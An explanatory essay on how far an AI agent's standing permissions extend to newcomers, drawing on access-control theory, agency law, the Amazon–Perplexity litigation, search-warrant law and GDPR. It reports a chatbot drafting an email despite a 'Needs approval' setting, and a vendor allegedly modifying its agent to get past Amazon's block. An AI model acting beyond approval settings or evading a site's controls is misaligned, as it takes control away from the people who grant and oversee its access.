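# Scoping an AI agent's standing permissions for people and systems not known in advance

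## What a standing permission is and how newcomers come to depend on it

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone by using tools to do things such as open files, send messages and place orders. A standing permission lets an agent perform a certain kind of act repeatedly without new approval each time. The person or organisation that gives the permission is the grantor. Human staff have long had standing permissions too. For example, a clerk may be allowed to reorder paper whenever the cupboard is empty.

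The alternative is approval of a single act, in which the agent stops, describes what it is about to do, and waits for a yes. Software often offers both. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Some of the proposals copy the mobile phone options "Always", "Once" and "Never", where "Always" creates a standing permission and "Once" approves one act. Anthropic's Claude chatbot had the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Even with "Needs approval" selected, the chatbot created an email draft without asking. When Michael and Roesner queried this, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

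Approving each act separately keeps the grantor in control, but it takes attention, which is limited. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues describe a user who is suspicious at first and gives an agent very little, then grants nearly every further request, then clicks OK without reading, and finally grants broad permissions to stop the interruptions. The example is only an illustration, but Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people granted too much when prompts overwhelmed them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* also argues that, for small, predictable jobs, the overhead of negotiating and verifying a task can exceed the task's value.

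The grantor therefore settles a scope in advance. *Artificial Id* (2026) defines standing delegation as the scope within which a system may act on a user's behalf without the user specifying each later action. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) builds a framework on the same idea and adds a safeguard. The long-lived permission cannot be used to act, only to issue a short-lived permission for each run of the agent. This provides a regular opportunity to check whether the rules have changed, but it does not clarify a vague scope, because each short-lived permission inherits its wording from the long-lived one.

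Unlike a single approval, which ends with the act it covers, a standing permission can also become outdated. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and permissions between tasks, describes permissions that silently widen from one purpose to another, and permissions that an agent still holds long after the consent behind them has lapsed. The people and companies around the agent also change while a permission remains in force.

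### The Harbour project

A hypothetical design firm is working on the signs and furniture for a ferry terminal, a project it calls Harbour. In March the firm's director gives its assistant agent two written permissions. The agent may share Harbour files with "the project team", and it may spend up to 500 euros a month on supplies. The team then has six members, all employees, and the director doesn't name them because everyone in the office knows who they are. The Harbour folder holds floor plans, minutes of client meetings, and a cost estimate that shows the firm's margins. The agent orders supplies from one shop, where the firm has had an account for years.

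Over the next six months four newcomers appear.

| Month | Newcomer | What happens | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | A contractor, a freelance lighting designer whom the project lead has hired for three weeks | She writes to the agent and asks for the floor plans | Requester |
| June | The client's lawyer | One of the designers tells the agent to send him the cost estimate | Recipient |
| July | A hosted summarising service, which runs on another company's servers | The project lead wants a digest of the minutes; the agent finds the service and would upload the minutes to it | Delegate |
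| September | The supplier, after another company has bought it | The shop keeps its name and website, but the agent's next payment would go to the new owner's bank account | Successor |

Each is an unforeseen party: a person, organisation, agent or service that the grantor did not identify when giving the permission. The roles matter because a check that catches a newcomer in one role can miss a newcomer in another. A requester asks the agent to use its permission, so the agent at least sees a message from a stranger. A recipient gets information, money or access through the agent's act and may not have asked for anything. The lawyer, for example, has sent no message, and the designer who gives the instruction belongs to the team, so an agent that checks only who is asking finds nothing unusual. A delegate is another agent, tool or service to which the agent hands part of its work, so the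 agent itself brings the newcomer in. A successor is a known party that has changed since the grant, for example through a new owner or software version, and it will pass any check that compares names. One party can hold two roles at once, like the contractor, who asks for the plans and would receive them.

In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make a similar division, starting from the act. Their example is an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, which they say needs a separate decision for each of four steps: reading the records, handing the draft to another agent for review, uploading material to a hosted service, and sending the result outside the organisation. Permission for one step does not extend to the next. On this view, the Harbour agent's permission to read the minutes does not settle whether it may make the upload. Zhou and Zhang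 treat changes in a known party separately, observing that a tool may begin forwarding data to an outside service while its name and accepted inputs stay the same.

### Identity and authority

Authentication confirms who someone is, and authorisation determines what they may do. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* and ask that a third party be able to verify both whom an agent acts for and what that person has allowed. In the contractor's case, authentication is the easy part. The firm's mail system can establish that the message comes from her, but the agent still will not know whether "the project team" includes a freelancer on a three-week engagement.

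Computer systems have two classic ways of recording authorisation, and *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the standard definitions. An access control list belongs to an object, such as a folder, and names everyone who may use it. A capability is an "unforgeable ticket" that proves the right of whoever presents it to use the object it names. The Harbour folder might have a list with seven entries, for the six employees and the agent's own account. A capability would be more like a secret link that opens one floor plan for anyone who has the link. An access token is a piece of data that a program sends with each request to an online service, and OAuth is the usual standard for issuing one. Access tokens often work like capabilities, at least in the simple form in which possession is enough.

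With a list, somebody who has access and wants to share it must ask the owner to add a name. Bucci and colleagues point out that when the owner is away, people wait or lend out their login. With capabilities, a holder can pass on part of a permission without asking and, in a well-designed system, withdraw that part separately later. So the contractor has to wait for somebody to add her to a list, but she can use a link as soon as somebody forwards it, and so can anyone she forwards it to. Neither outcome depends on what the director meant in March. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a companion draft by Bucci and Lu, traces this to the credential itself, which may specify a class of actions a system can perform but omit the purposes and conditions of the original grant.

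Two design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder recur throughout the literature on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, which limits the damage when something goes wrong. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. It also implies distrust of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. An agent would be reusing an old result if it marked the Harbour supplier as approved in March and relied on that approval in September without checking again.

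### The confused deputy

A permission can also go wrong even when every individual check gives the correct answer. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so they gave the compiler a licence, or standing permission, to write files in that directory.

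The company's billing file was in SYSX too. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the output destroyed the billing data.

Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the output, because it was correct until the staff added the licence. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not indicate which one a particular write relied on. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy became convinced that capabilities were the remedy. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, and users would supply their own ticket for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no ticket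 for it.

The Harbour agent is in the compiler's position. The folder's access list admits the agent but not the contractor. If she names a file and the agent fetches it with its own access, she gets what the list denied her. Hardy's remedy would prevent this by requiring her to present a ticket that somebody had given her. But then it matters whether the project lead, who hired her, was entitled to give her one, or only the director, who wrote the permission.

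### When the program chooses its own steps

Tymshare's compiler at least did much the same thing on every run, so a careful engineer could have listed its file accesses beforehand, which isn't possible for an agent. Zhou and Zhang explain that in conventional distributed systems the code fixes which component calls which, whereas an agent composes the sequence while it works, from text that mixes instructions with material it has found. The plan is often incomplete when the grantor gives the permission. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that an agent can also discover other agents and interact with them at run time, and concludes that nobody can realistically list every operation to allow.

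The agent's choice of method may then determine whether an unforeseen party is involved at all. The agent could have summarised the minutes itself, without any outside service seeing them. Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege has to start with the choice of plan. Every permission in an intrusive plan may be necessary to that plan, so a system that trims permissions only after the agent has chosen a method would approve them all.

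*Overlaying Governance* proposes reusing an organisation's existing access rules, so that an employee's assistant inherits that employee's access to documents. This is sensible for reading and spares the firm a second set of rules. It helps much less with sharing. The designer's right to open the cost estimate does not determine whether the client's lawyer may see it, and the contractor has no existing rights that an assistant could inherit.

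Bucci and Lu attribute the difficulty to judgement. They say that human delegates can interpret an ambiguous instruction, ask about it or decline, while automated systems act to the extent that their rules permit. This is too strong for agents built on language models, which can interpret "the project team" and can stop and ask. Claude's inference about the email draft was an interpretation, whether or not it was a good one. The difficulty with such agents is that their interpretation is not evidence of what the grantor meant, and a director who gave a standing permission to be left alone may never find out that the agent had to interpret it.

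### Two errors and their costs

The agent can extend the permission too far, or it can refuse someone the grantor would have wanted it to serve. It can make either error with each of the four newcomers, but the consequences differ a good deal.

Mistakes with money are less serious than mistakes with files. If the director would have stopped buying from the shop under its new owner, the monthly limit keeps the agent from spending more than 500 euros there before the next month begins, and a refund may be possible. If the agent wrongly stops ordering, the model-maker runs out of board and the model is late. No such limit applies to files. Once the lawyer has the cost estimate, the client can read the firm's margins in the middle of a negotiation, and as Zhou and Zhang note, revoking access does not recall information already delivered. Minutes already on the summarising service's servers can't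 be recalled either. Refusing the service does little harm, since the agent can write the digest itself, though perhaps less well. Refusing the contractor does more, because the firm is paying her for three weeks and she cannot start without the floor plans.

The two errors also differ in how soon anyone notices them. People have long argued for denying access by default on the grounds that a mistaken refusal comes to light quickly, because the person refused complains, while a mistaken grant can go unnoticed in normal use. The contractor, for example, would phone the project lead within the hour. The argument is weaker when the refused party has nobody to complain to or does not know about the refusal, and it leaves out what people do next. Bucci and colleagues warn that people who are blocked from passing on permissions get round the block by sharing credentials or relaying requests, after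 which the records no longer show who did what. A project lead in a hurry might well send the contractor the whole Harbour folder from a private mailbox, including the cost estimate, when she had asked only for the floor plans.

Tightening or loosening the rule trades one error for the other. Hardy saw this at Tymshare, where each new clause that let programs open another category of files made some previously secure programs insecure, and each new restriction broke programs that had a legitimate need to open the files. When he last wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

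## Deciding whether an existing permission covers a newcomer

However carefully a director writes a permission, the wording will leave it unclear whether some newcomers are covered. Courts have long dealt with this problem in the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. The person who gives the authority is called the principal. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, summarised the American rules in the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006). It isn't legislation, but American courts often rely on it.

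Agency law applies to software only by analogy. *Agency*, a teaching text from Open Casebook, explains that an agency relationship needs the consent of both sides. A program cannot consent, owe anyone loyalty or pay damages, and a comment in the Restatement classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If the Harbour agent sends a file to the wrong person, the parties to any lawsuit will be people and companies. The rules are still useful because they concern how to interpret an instruction like the one the director has given.

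An agent that meets a newcomer, or a person reviewing what it did, can work through four questions in order:

1. Could the grantor give this permission at all?
2. Do its words and purpose cover this newcomer and this act?
3. Are circumstances still such that the grantor would agree?
4. Would the agent be choosing within the grant, rather than enlarging it?

The agent needs a yes to all four questions, and otherwise it needs a fresh approval. Sections 2.01 and 2.02 of the Restatement supply the rules on words and purpose, and section 3.09 supplies the rule on changed circumstances, but the Restatement contains no such list. The distinction between choosing and enlarging comes from research on access control. The question about the grantor's own power comes first because interpreting a permission is pointless if the grantor had no right to give it.

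### Could the grantor give the permission?

People can give an agent only the authority they have themselves. If the firm has promised to keep the minutes of its client meetings confidential, the director cannot undo that promise by giving the agent a broad permission. The same limit applies to other people's computer systems. The director can tell the agent to buy from a shop, but the shop's owner may not accept software agents as customers.

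The leading case on such a refusal is the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, no federal appeals court had previously ruled on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. The law firm Ropes & Gray recounts that Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to attach a label (a "user-agent string") that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025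 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version designed to get round it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation after Amazon told it to stop. Mondaq reports that she barred Perplexity from using AI agents in those systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained.

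The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA for causing messages to go out on Facebook's website. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) states the principle lawyers take from that case, which is that a platform's operator can revoke a third party's access even if the user has consented to it. On this view, it made no difference that Amazon's customers had told Comet to log in for them.

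The appeals court paused the injunction before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. Three judges heard the appeal in Seattle on 11 June and set the injunction aside on 4 August.

The Ninth Circuit panel started from the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person, and the panel called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*), so the judges had to decide which person had gained access. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the answer depended on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions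 for navigating the site. Because only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, the panel concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity had not.

This allowed the panel to distinguish *Power Ventures*, where the company's own systems had caused the messages to be sent on Facebook directly. The panel also cited the rule of lenity, under which courts interpret unclear criminal statutes in favour of the accused. On Amazon's theory, people could face criminal liability for using an AI-assisted browser. According to Cooley, the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract. The company had argued that the assistant might miss the best price or product.

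In the ruling, the judges considered only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. They said the result might be different for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation, or whether Amazon had shown the $5,000 of loss that the CFAA requires. They also left aside contract and tort claims, and a footnote preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service.

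Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. It also blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) notes that both moves rely on contract law, with a popup telling Muse's users that an unauthorised agent breaches the conditions they accepted. On 1 December a federal judge in California dismissed part of the amended suit but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). If the assistant reaches Amazon by a different route on those devices, the August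 reasoning may not protect Perplexity there.

The ruling lends some support to a presumption of authorisation, under which software directed by a user may do on a website whatever that user may do there. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in the case, argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog that published McCarthy's article, adds a practical reason for the presumption in his comments there. He warns that if contractual barriers multiply, people will have to check whether they are allowed to visit each service or risk serious liability by accident.

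Amazon replies, in the petition that MLex (2026) summarises, that website owners are entitled to guard against rogue agents and are best placed to do it. Goldman sees merit in this argument and asks why the law shouldn't back Amazon's clearly stated wishes, though he also expects owners to claim more control than they need. The presumption is reasonable while an owner is silent, because people need some assumption to act on and most sites welcome customers. It is much weaker when the owner has expressly refused. The Ninth Circuit didn't have to weigh Amazon's refusal because it had decided that Perplexity was not the one accessing the site.

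A grantor's permission therefore settles only what the grantor allows the agent to do, and the owner of a system can still object. That objection can be expensive even when no hacking law applies. Ropes & Gray cites hiQ Labs, which collected public data from LinkedIn and won on the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a judgment for LinkedIn that included $500,000 in damages. If the new owner of the Harbour firm's supplier bars automated purchases, the director's allowance of 500 euros a month doesn't give the agent a right to shop there.

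### What the words and purpose cover

Under section 2.01 of the Restatement, an agent acts with actual authority if it reasonably believes at the time that the principal wants it to act that way. The belief must rest on what the principal has communicated to the agent, in words or by conduct. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook reprints, extends authority to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. In the casebook's example, an agent told to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console.

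Under Section 2.02, if the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning prevails. For example, if a director once told the agent that "the team" means the firm's own staff, that definition applies even if most people would understand the phrase differently. If the agent doesn't know the principal's meaning, the words mean what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take them to mean in context, given the circumstances the agent has notice of and its duty to the principal.

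One of the Restatement's illustrations shows that what an agent knows her principal meant can override the literal wording of a permission. A photographer authorises her business manager to endorse and deposit cheques, and the manager understands from their conversations that she may not enter into other agreements. A publisher sends a cheque with a printed statement on the back that endorsing it releases all claims against the publisher. Although the photographer authorised her to endorse cheques, the manager has no authority to release the claims. A software agent can be in the same position when it ticks a box to accept a service's terms.

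The law judges what a permission covers by the agent's reasonable understanding at the time of the act. This puts the risk of unclear wording on the principal, who chose the words, and the risk of disregarding known facts on the agent. A test based on the principal's private wishes would hold agents to something they had no means of finding out, and would let principals disown anything that turned out badly. A test based on what the words meant on the day of the grant would let an agent ignore everything it had learned since.

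When the agent is software, the reasonable person has to be someone reviewing the case, not the model. The reviewer will need to establish what the agent had notice of. If the director explained what "the team" meant in an email in April, the explanation might have been in the agent's memory, or only in a mailbox the agent could have searched. The Restatement was written with people in mind, and its wording leaves open which of these is enough to give a program notice.

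The argument for reading a permission narrowly and literally is that the director can predict what the agent will do. A simple program can check a list of names, and an outsider cannot persuade the agent by inventing a plausible connection with the project. If the reading turns out too narrow, the director can add a sentence to the permission. Courts are also wary of judging computer access by purpose when criminal penalties are at stake. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), as Ropes & Gray summarises it, the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering off-limits files or folders, not by using permitted access for an improper purpose.

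The best argument for reading a permission by its purpose is that the director wrote it with the facts of March in mind, and nobody can write down every detail. A driver who took instructions strictly literally would need separate permission to buy petrol. Literal reading can also allow too much. The cost estimate is a Harbour file, so on a literal reading the agent may share it with anyone who counts as a team member, including a freelancer who may work for a competitor next month.

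Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was the Restatement's reporter, or lead drafter, connects interpretation with loyalty in *The Fiduciary Character of Agency and the Interpretation of Instructions* (2014). In her account, an agent's duty of loyalty shapes how it should interpret instructions. The agent should try to work out what the principal wants, and may not exploit a gap or a literal meaning that it knows the principal did not intend. (Section 8.06, on a principal's consent to conduct that would otherwise breach that duty, is a separate matter.)

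Section 2.02 favours interpreting a permission by its purpose, but that was easier to justify when agents were people. An employee who misjudges what the director wanted may lose their job or be sued for damages, which encourages care. A program faces no comparable penalty, and a persuasive message can mislead it about the purpose. It therefore makes sense to let the agent hold back whenever the purpose gives it reason to, but the agent should rely on purpose to go beyond the plain words only where a mistake would do little harm or the firm could reverse it.

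### Have circumstances changed?

Section 3.09 sets out two ways in which an agent's authority ends. It can end on terms the principal and agent agreed, such as an expiry date. It can also end, without the principal saying anything, when circumstances change so that the agent should reasonably conclude the principal would no longer agree to the act. If a member of the Harbour team leaves to work for a rival firm, the agent should stop sending him files even if nobody has updated the permission. Because the standard is what the agent *should* conclude, its authority ends even if it overlooks an obvious change.

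Most changes raise doubt about a permission without ending it. When another company buys the Harbour firm's supplier in September, the director may not care who owns the shop as long as it delivers board and paper. The new bank account is more worrying, since a fraudster would also announce a change of account. Neither change shows that the director would refuse to pay, so section 3.09 probably doesn't end the permission. But under section 2.01 the agent still needs a reasonable belief that the director wants this payment made, and an unexplained change of account can remove that belief. The agent should then hold the payment, but it may still buy supplies elsewhere.

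None of this helps if the agent reads only the text of its permission before it acts. Somebody has to decide which facts it must also check each time, such as the staff list, the project's status and the payee's details.

### Choosing within the grant or enlarging it

Agents often have to find out who fits a description, which is ordinary work within a permission. Zhou and Zhang distinguish this from adding someone to the permission. In their example of the assistant that prepares a report, a trusted directory may supply evidence of who the authorised recipient is, but it has no role that allows it to approve further disclosure. They also distinguish a grant, which delegates part of the user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, in which the user or a designated reviewer explicitly confirms a sensitive operation or expands the grant.

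Suppose the director had told the agent to send the final drawings to "the client's project manager". The agent checks the client's staff page, finds that a new manager took over in June, and sends the drawings to her. The permission covers her because it was for whoever held the post. If her automatic reply asks for copies to go to an outside consultant as well, complying would expand the permission, because the director never gave her the power to add recipients.

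In practice the distinction depends on whether the agent is missing a fact, which it may get from any source reliable enough for the purpose, or a decision, which has to come from the grantor or someone to whom the grantor has left it. The same applies when the agent wants to bring in a helper, such as the hosted summarising service. Agency law has its own rule on subagents in section 3.15.

An agent can't assume that a permission covers a newcomer just because involving them would help with the task. Zhou and Zhang regard Task Shield, which checks whether each of an agent's actions contributes to the user's task, as a test of relevance that doesn't grant authority by itself. Progent, another system in their survey, checks each tool call against a policy and requires approval before the policy expands. Other systems predict what a user would be willing to share. An accurate prediction can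 help the agent interpret what the director's words were meant to cover, but if those words plainly leave someone out, the agent still needs to ask, even if it predicts that the director would say yes.

### The contractor and the lawyer

The four questions give different answers for two of the Harbour newcomers.

| Question | The contractor asks for the floor plans | A designer asks the agent to send the cost estimate to the client's lawyer |
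|---|---|---|
| Could the director permit it? | Yes, unless the client has restricted the plans to the firm's employees | Yes, because the estimate belongs to the firm |
| Do the words and purpose cover it? | The words are unclear, but the purpose fits, since she needs the plans for her work | No, because he works for the client and is not on the project team |
| Would the director still agree? | Yes, while her three-week engagement lasts | No, because the firm is negotiating with his client |
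| Is the agent choosing within the grant? | Yes, if the project lead decides who joins the team | No, it would be adding a recipient |
| Result | Send the floor plans but not the cost estimate | Do not send it without the director's approval |

Whether the permission covers the contractor depends on who decides team membership. The director may have been thinking only of employees, whose contracts bind them to confidentiality, but described the group instead of naming six people. If the project lead is in charge of staffing, the contractor's signed agreement shows that she has joined, and the agent can look it up. This holds even if the lead has no authority over the files. If the director alone decides who joins, the agreement shows only that the lead wants her on the team, and the agent has to ask. The best available evidence of who decides is how the firm treated earlier freelancers.

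The lighting designer should not receive the cost estimate, even though she is a member of the team and the estimate is a Harbour file. She can do her work without knowing the firm's margins, and a reasonable person in the agent's position would see that the director had no reason to share them with her.

The designer's instruction makes no difference in the lawyer's case. The permission lets team members receive files, but not decide who else may receive them. An address book can confirm the lawyer's name and employer, which helps the agent avoid an impostor, but the director would still not have approved sending him the file. The answer might change if the director had also told the agent to give the client's representatives any document they ask for. The agent could then verify that the lawyer is a representative. It would still have good reason to stop, because it should doubt that the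 director meant to include the firm's margins while the two sides were negotiating the price.

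## Deciding which acts need authorisation party by party

Anyone who writes a standing permission has to decide beforehand which acts need individual authorisation, meaning approval for one identified party or for one act towards that party. A general permission also covers parties the grantor has not identified. For example, the client's lawyer can receive the cost estimate only if the director approves him specifically, while the contractor can receive the floor plans under a permission that doesn't mention her.

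Several branches of law have had to make the same choice. Some of their rules would bind the Harbour firm directly, as data protection law would if the minutes name members of the client's staff. Others apply only by analogy, but they show what lawmakers feared from general permissions and what they would accept instead of a named party.

### Searches of people the warrant does not describe

In the eighteenth century, general warrants let British officials search without specifying in advance whom or what they suspected. Reason's *In Big Win for Fourth Amendment Advocates* (2026) quotes defence lawyers in a recent case who said such warrants let the government "search first and develop suspicions later". They were arguing for a client, but the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution addresses the same danger. It requires a warrant to rest on probable cause and to particularly describe the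 place to search and the persons or things to seize. Lawyers call the second requirement particularity.

Before searching a particular place, officers must persuade a magistrate who has no part in the investigation that there is a fair probability of finding evidence there. The magistrate's description of the place then limits where they may look.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979) concerns people who are present during a search but not named in the warrant. An informant had told police that Greg, a bartender at the Aurora Tap Tavern, kept tinfoil packets on him and would have heroin for sale on 1 March 1976. A judge issued a warrant to search the tavern and Greg. When police entered that afternoon, one officer patted down all the customers, between nine and thirteen people. He felt a cigarette pack with something in it in Ventura Ybarra's pocket. After searching the other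 customers, he returned to Ybarra, took out the pack and found six packets of heroin inside.

An Illinois statute let officers with a warrant search anyone on the premises to protect themselves or to stop people from hiding what the officers were looking for. The state appeals court upheld Ybarra's conviction, reasoning that the tavern was a single room where somebody was evidently selling heroin, and that Ybarra was not an innocent stranger there. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that when a search requires probable cause, the police must have probable cause specific to the person they search, and that merely being near a suspect isn't enough. Each customer had his own protection against being searched, separate from Greg's and the owner's, and the police knew nothing about Ybarra except that he was there.

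*Ybarra* does not require a warrant to name everyone it covers. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a warrant could itself authorise searches of unnamed people in a place, given probable cause to believe that people there will have drugs. The grounds for the search would then apply to the whole group. It is similarly useful to check whether the reason for an agent's permission applies to everyone it covers. If the director let the agent share files with everyone on the Harbour mailing list, the permission would include the client's lawyer as soon as somebody added him for one meeting invitation, although being on the list is no reason for him to see the firm's margins. But the reason for sharing floor plans, which is that people need them for their work, applies to any lighting designer the firm hires.

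### Choosing whom to search after the warrant

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a warrant that described people by where their phones had been. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant ordering Google to hand over data on phones within 150 metres of the building during the hour around the robbery.

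The search had three steps. Google first gave the police anonymous location data for 19 users. The officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied those users' movements over two hours, including movements outside the circle. The officers then chose three of the nine, and Google disclosed those users' names and phone numbers, including Okello Chatrie's.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie*, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search when they obtained the phone location data. Five of the six justices relied on a person's reasonable expectation of privacy in a phone's location, and Justice Gorsuch relied on property. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent the case back to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which must consider probable cause and particularity at each step. According to SCOTUSblog's *Chatrie v. United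 States*, the judgment issued on 31 July. The Court also set aside two other geofence rulings, from a Texas court and the Eleventh Circuit, and told those courts to reconsider in light of *Chatrie* (Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026)).

For a standing permission, the most instructive dispute is over how the officers narrowed 19 users to three. The warrant's only guidance was that they would "attempt to narrow down the list" by comparing the data with what they knew about the crime. Chatrie argued that this left the officers to define the search, which the magistrate should have done. The government replied that their discretion was reasonable. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held the second and third steps unlawful because they gave the officers a "roving commission". She noted that the officers had first asked for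 further data on all 19 users and shortened the list to nine only because Google insisted. The data on those nine still included three users' trips to and from homes, a school and a hospital.

Jackson wrote for two justices, so her view isn't the Court's holding. But her account shows that the warrant didn't narrow the search and that the officers relied on Google's resistance to do so. An agent told to share drawings with "relevant consultants" would have much the same freedom as the officers. Those who grant the permission can either state how to choose the consultants or make the choice themselves.

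The analogy with searches is limited because police search people against their will, whereas the director needs nobody's consent to give away the firm's own sketches. Looking at each party separately is most justified when the act affects someone other than the grantor, such as the client's employees whose remarks appear in the minutes.

### Data processors: general permission with notice

Data protection law also protects such people, but it allows a general permission under certain conditions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a sub-processor is another company that the processor brings in. For example, an employer (the controller) may use a payroll company (the processor) that rents its servers from another company (the sub-processor).

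Under *Article 28 Processor* (2016), a processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it engages another processor (a sub-processor). If the authorisation is specific, the controller approves each sub-processor separately. If it is general, the processor may choose sub-processors but must tell the controller about any intended addition or replacement so that the controller can object. According to *Controllers processors and subprocessors in chains*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the parties usually list approved sub-processors in their agreement, and the processor also publishes the list online and uses it to notify the controller of proposed changes.

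Besides notice, Article 28 requires the controller to use only processors that provide sufficient guarantees of proper technical and organisational protection, and it requires a binding contract to govern their work. A company that joins the chain is therefore bound by terms that protect the people whose data it handles, whereas the tavern's customers had no such terms.

A general authorisation might still leave a controller unaware of who holds its data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed this in *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024). The opinion concludes that the controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, even when the risk is low. The processor should supply these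 details unprompted and keep them up to date. A summary by the law firm HSF Kramer, *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend*, adds that the controller should also have a description of the processing that makes clear who is responsible for what.

The controller must know who the companies are whatever the risk, but it should check them more thoroughly when the processing is high-risk. It must always verify that a sub-processor offers sufficient guarantees, though it may rely on information from its processor and add to it where it looks incomplete or doubtful. The EDPB doesn't expect the controller to ask routinely for every sub-processing contract. The controller still makes the final decision on whether to engage a particular sub-processor, and is responsible for that decision.

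The law firm SEQ Legal finds two points in Article 28(2) puzzling. The text requires notice of changes but doesn't expressly require the processor to identify the first sub-processors, and it doesn't explain what an "opportunity to object" is. The EDPB's opinion, under which the controller should know every company in the chain, largely settles the first point. The second matters more for an agent, because if the agent may proceed despite an objection, the notice only informs the grantor. A permission should therefore state how long the grantor has to object and that an objection stops the act.

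The requirements also depend on who brings in the new service. If an outside company runs the Harbour agent and adds a summarising service of its own, that service is a sub-processor and Article 28(2) applies. In July, however, the firm's own agent finds the service and would upload the minutes for the firm. Because the agent is the firm's tool, the firm would be engaging a processor directly. If the minutes contain personal data, the firm needs sufficient guarantees and a contract before the upload, and notifying the director about the new service would not replace them.

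### Payments: approving an amount and a payee

EU payment rules start by requiring approval of each payment, then relax that requirement for payees the payer already trusts. For most electronic payments, a bank must apply strong customer authentication, which means checking at least two independent things, such as a password and possession of a phone. For remote payments, Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 also requires the bank to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to make the authentication code specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code, so a criminal who intercepts the approval of an 80-euro payment to a paper shop can't use it to send 800 euros somewhere else.

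Article 13 lets a payer set up a list of trusted beneficiaries. The bank must apply strong authentication when the payer creates or changes the list, but may skip it for later payments to anyone on the list. The payer has approved each payee individually, but only once. Authentication only confirms that an order came from the payer, so skipping it doesn't mean that the payer has agreed to every future payment.

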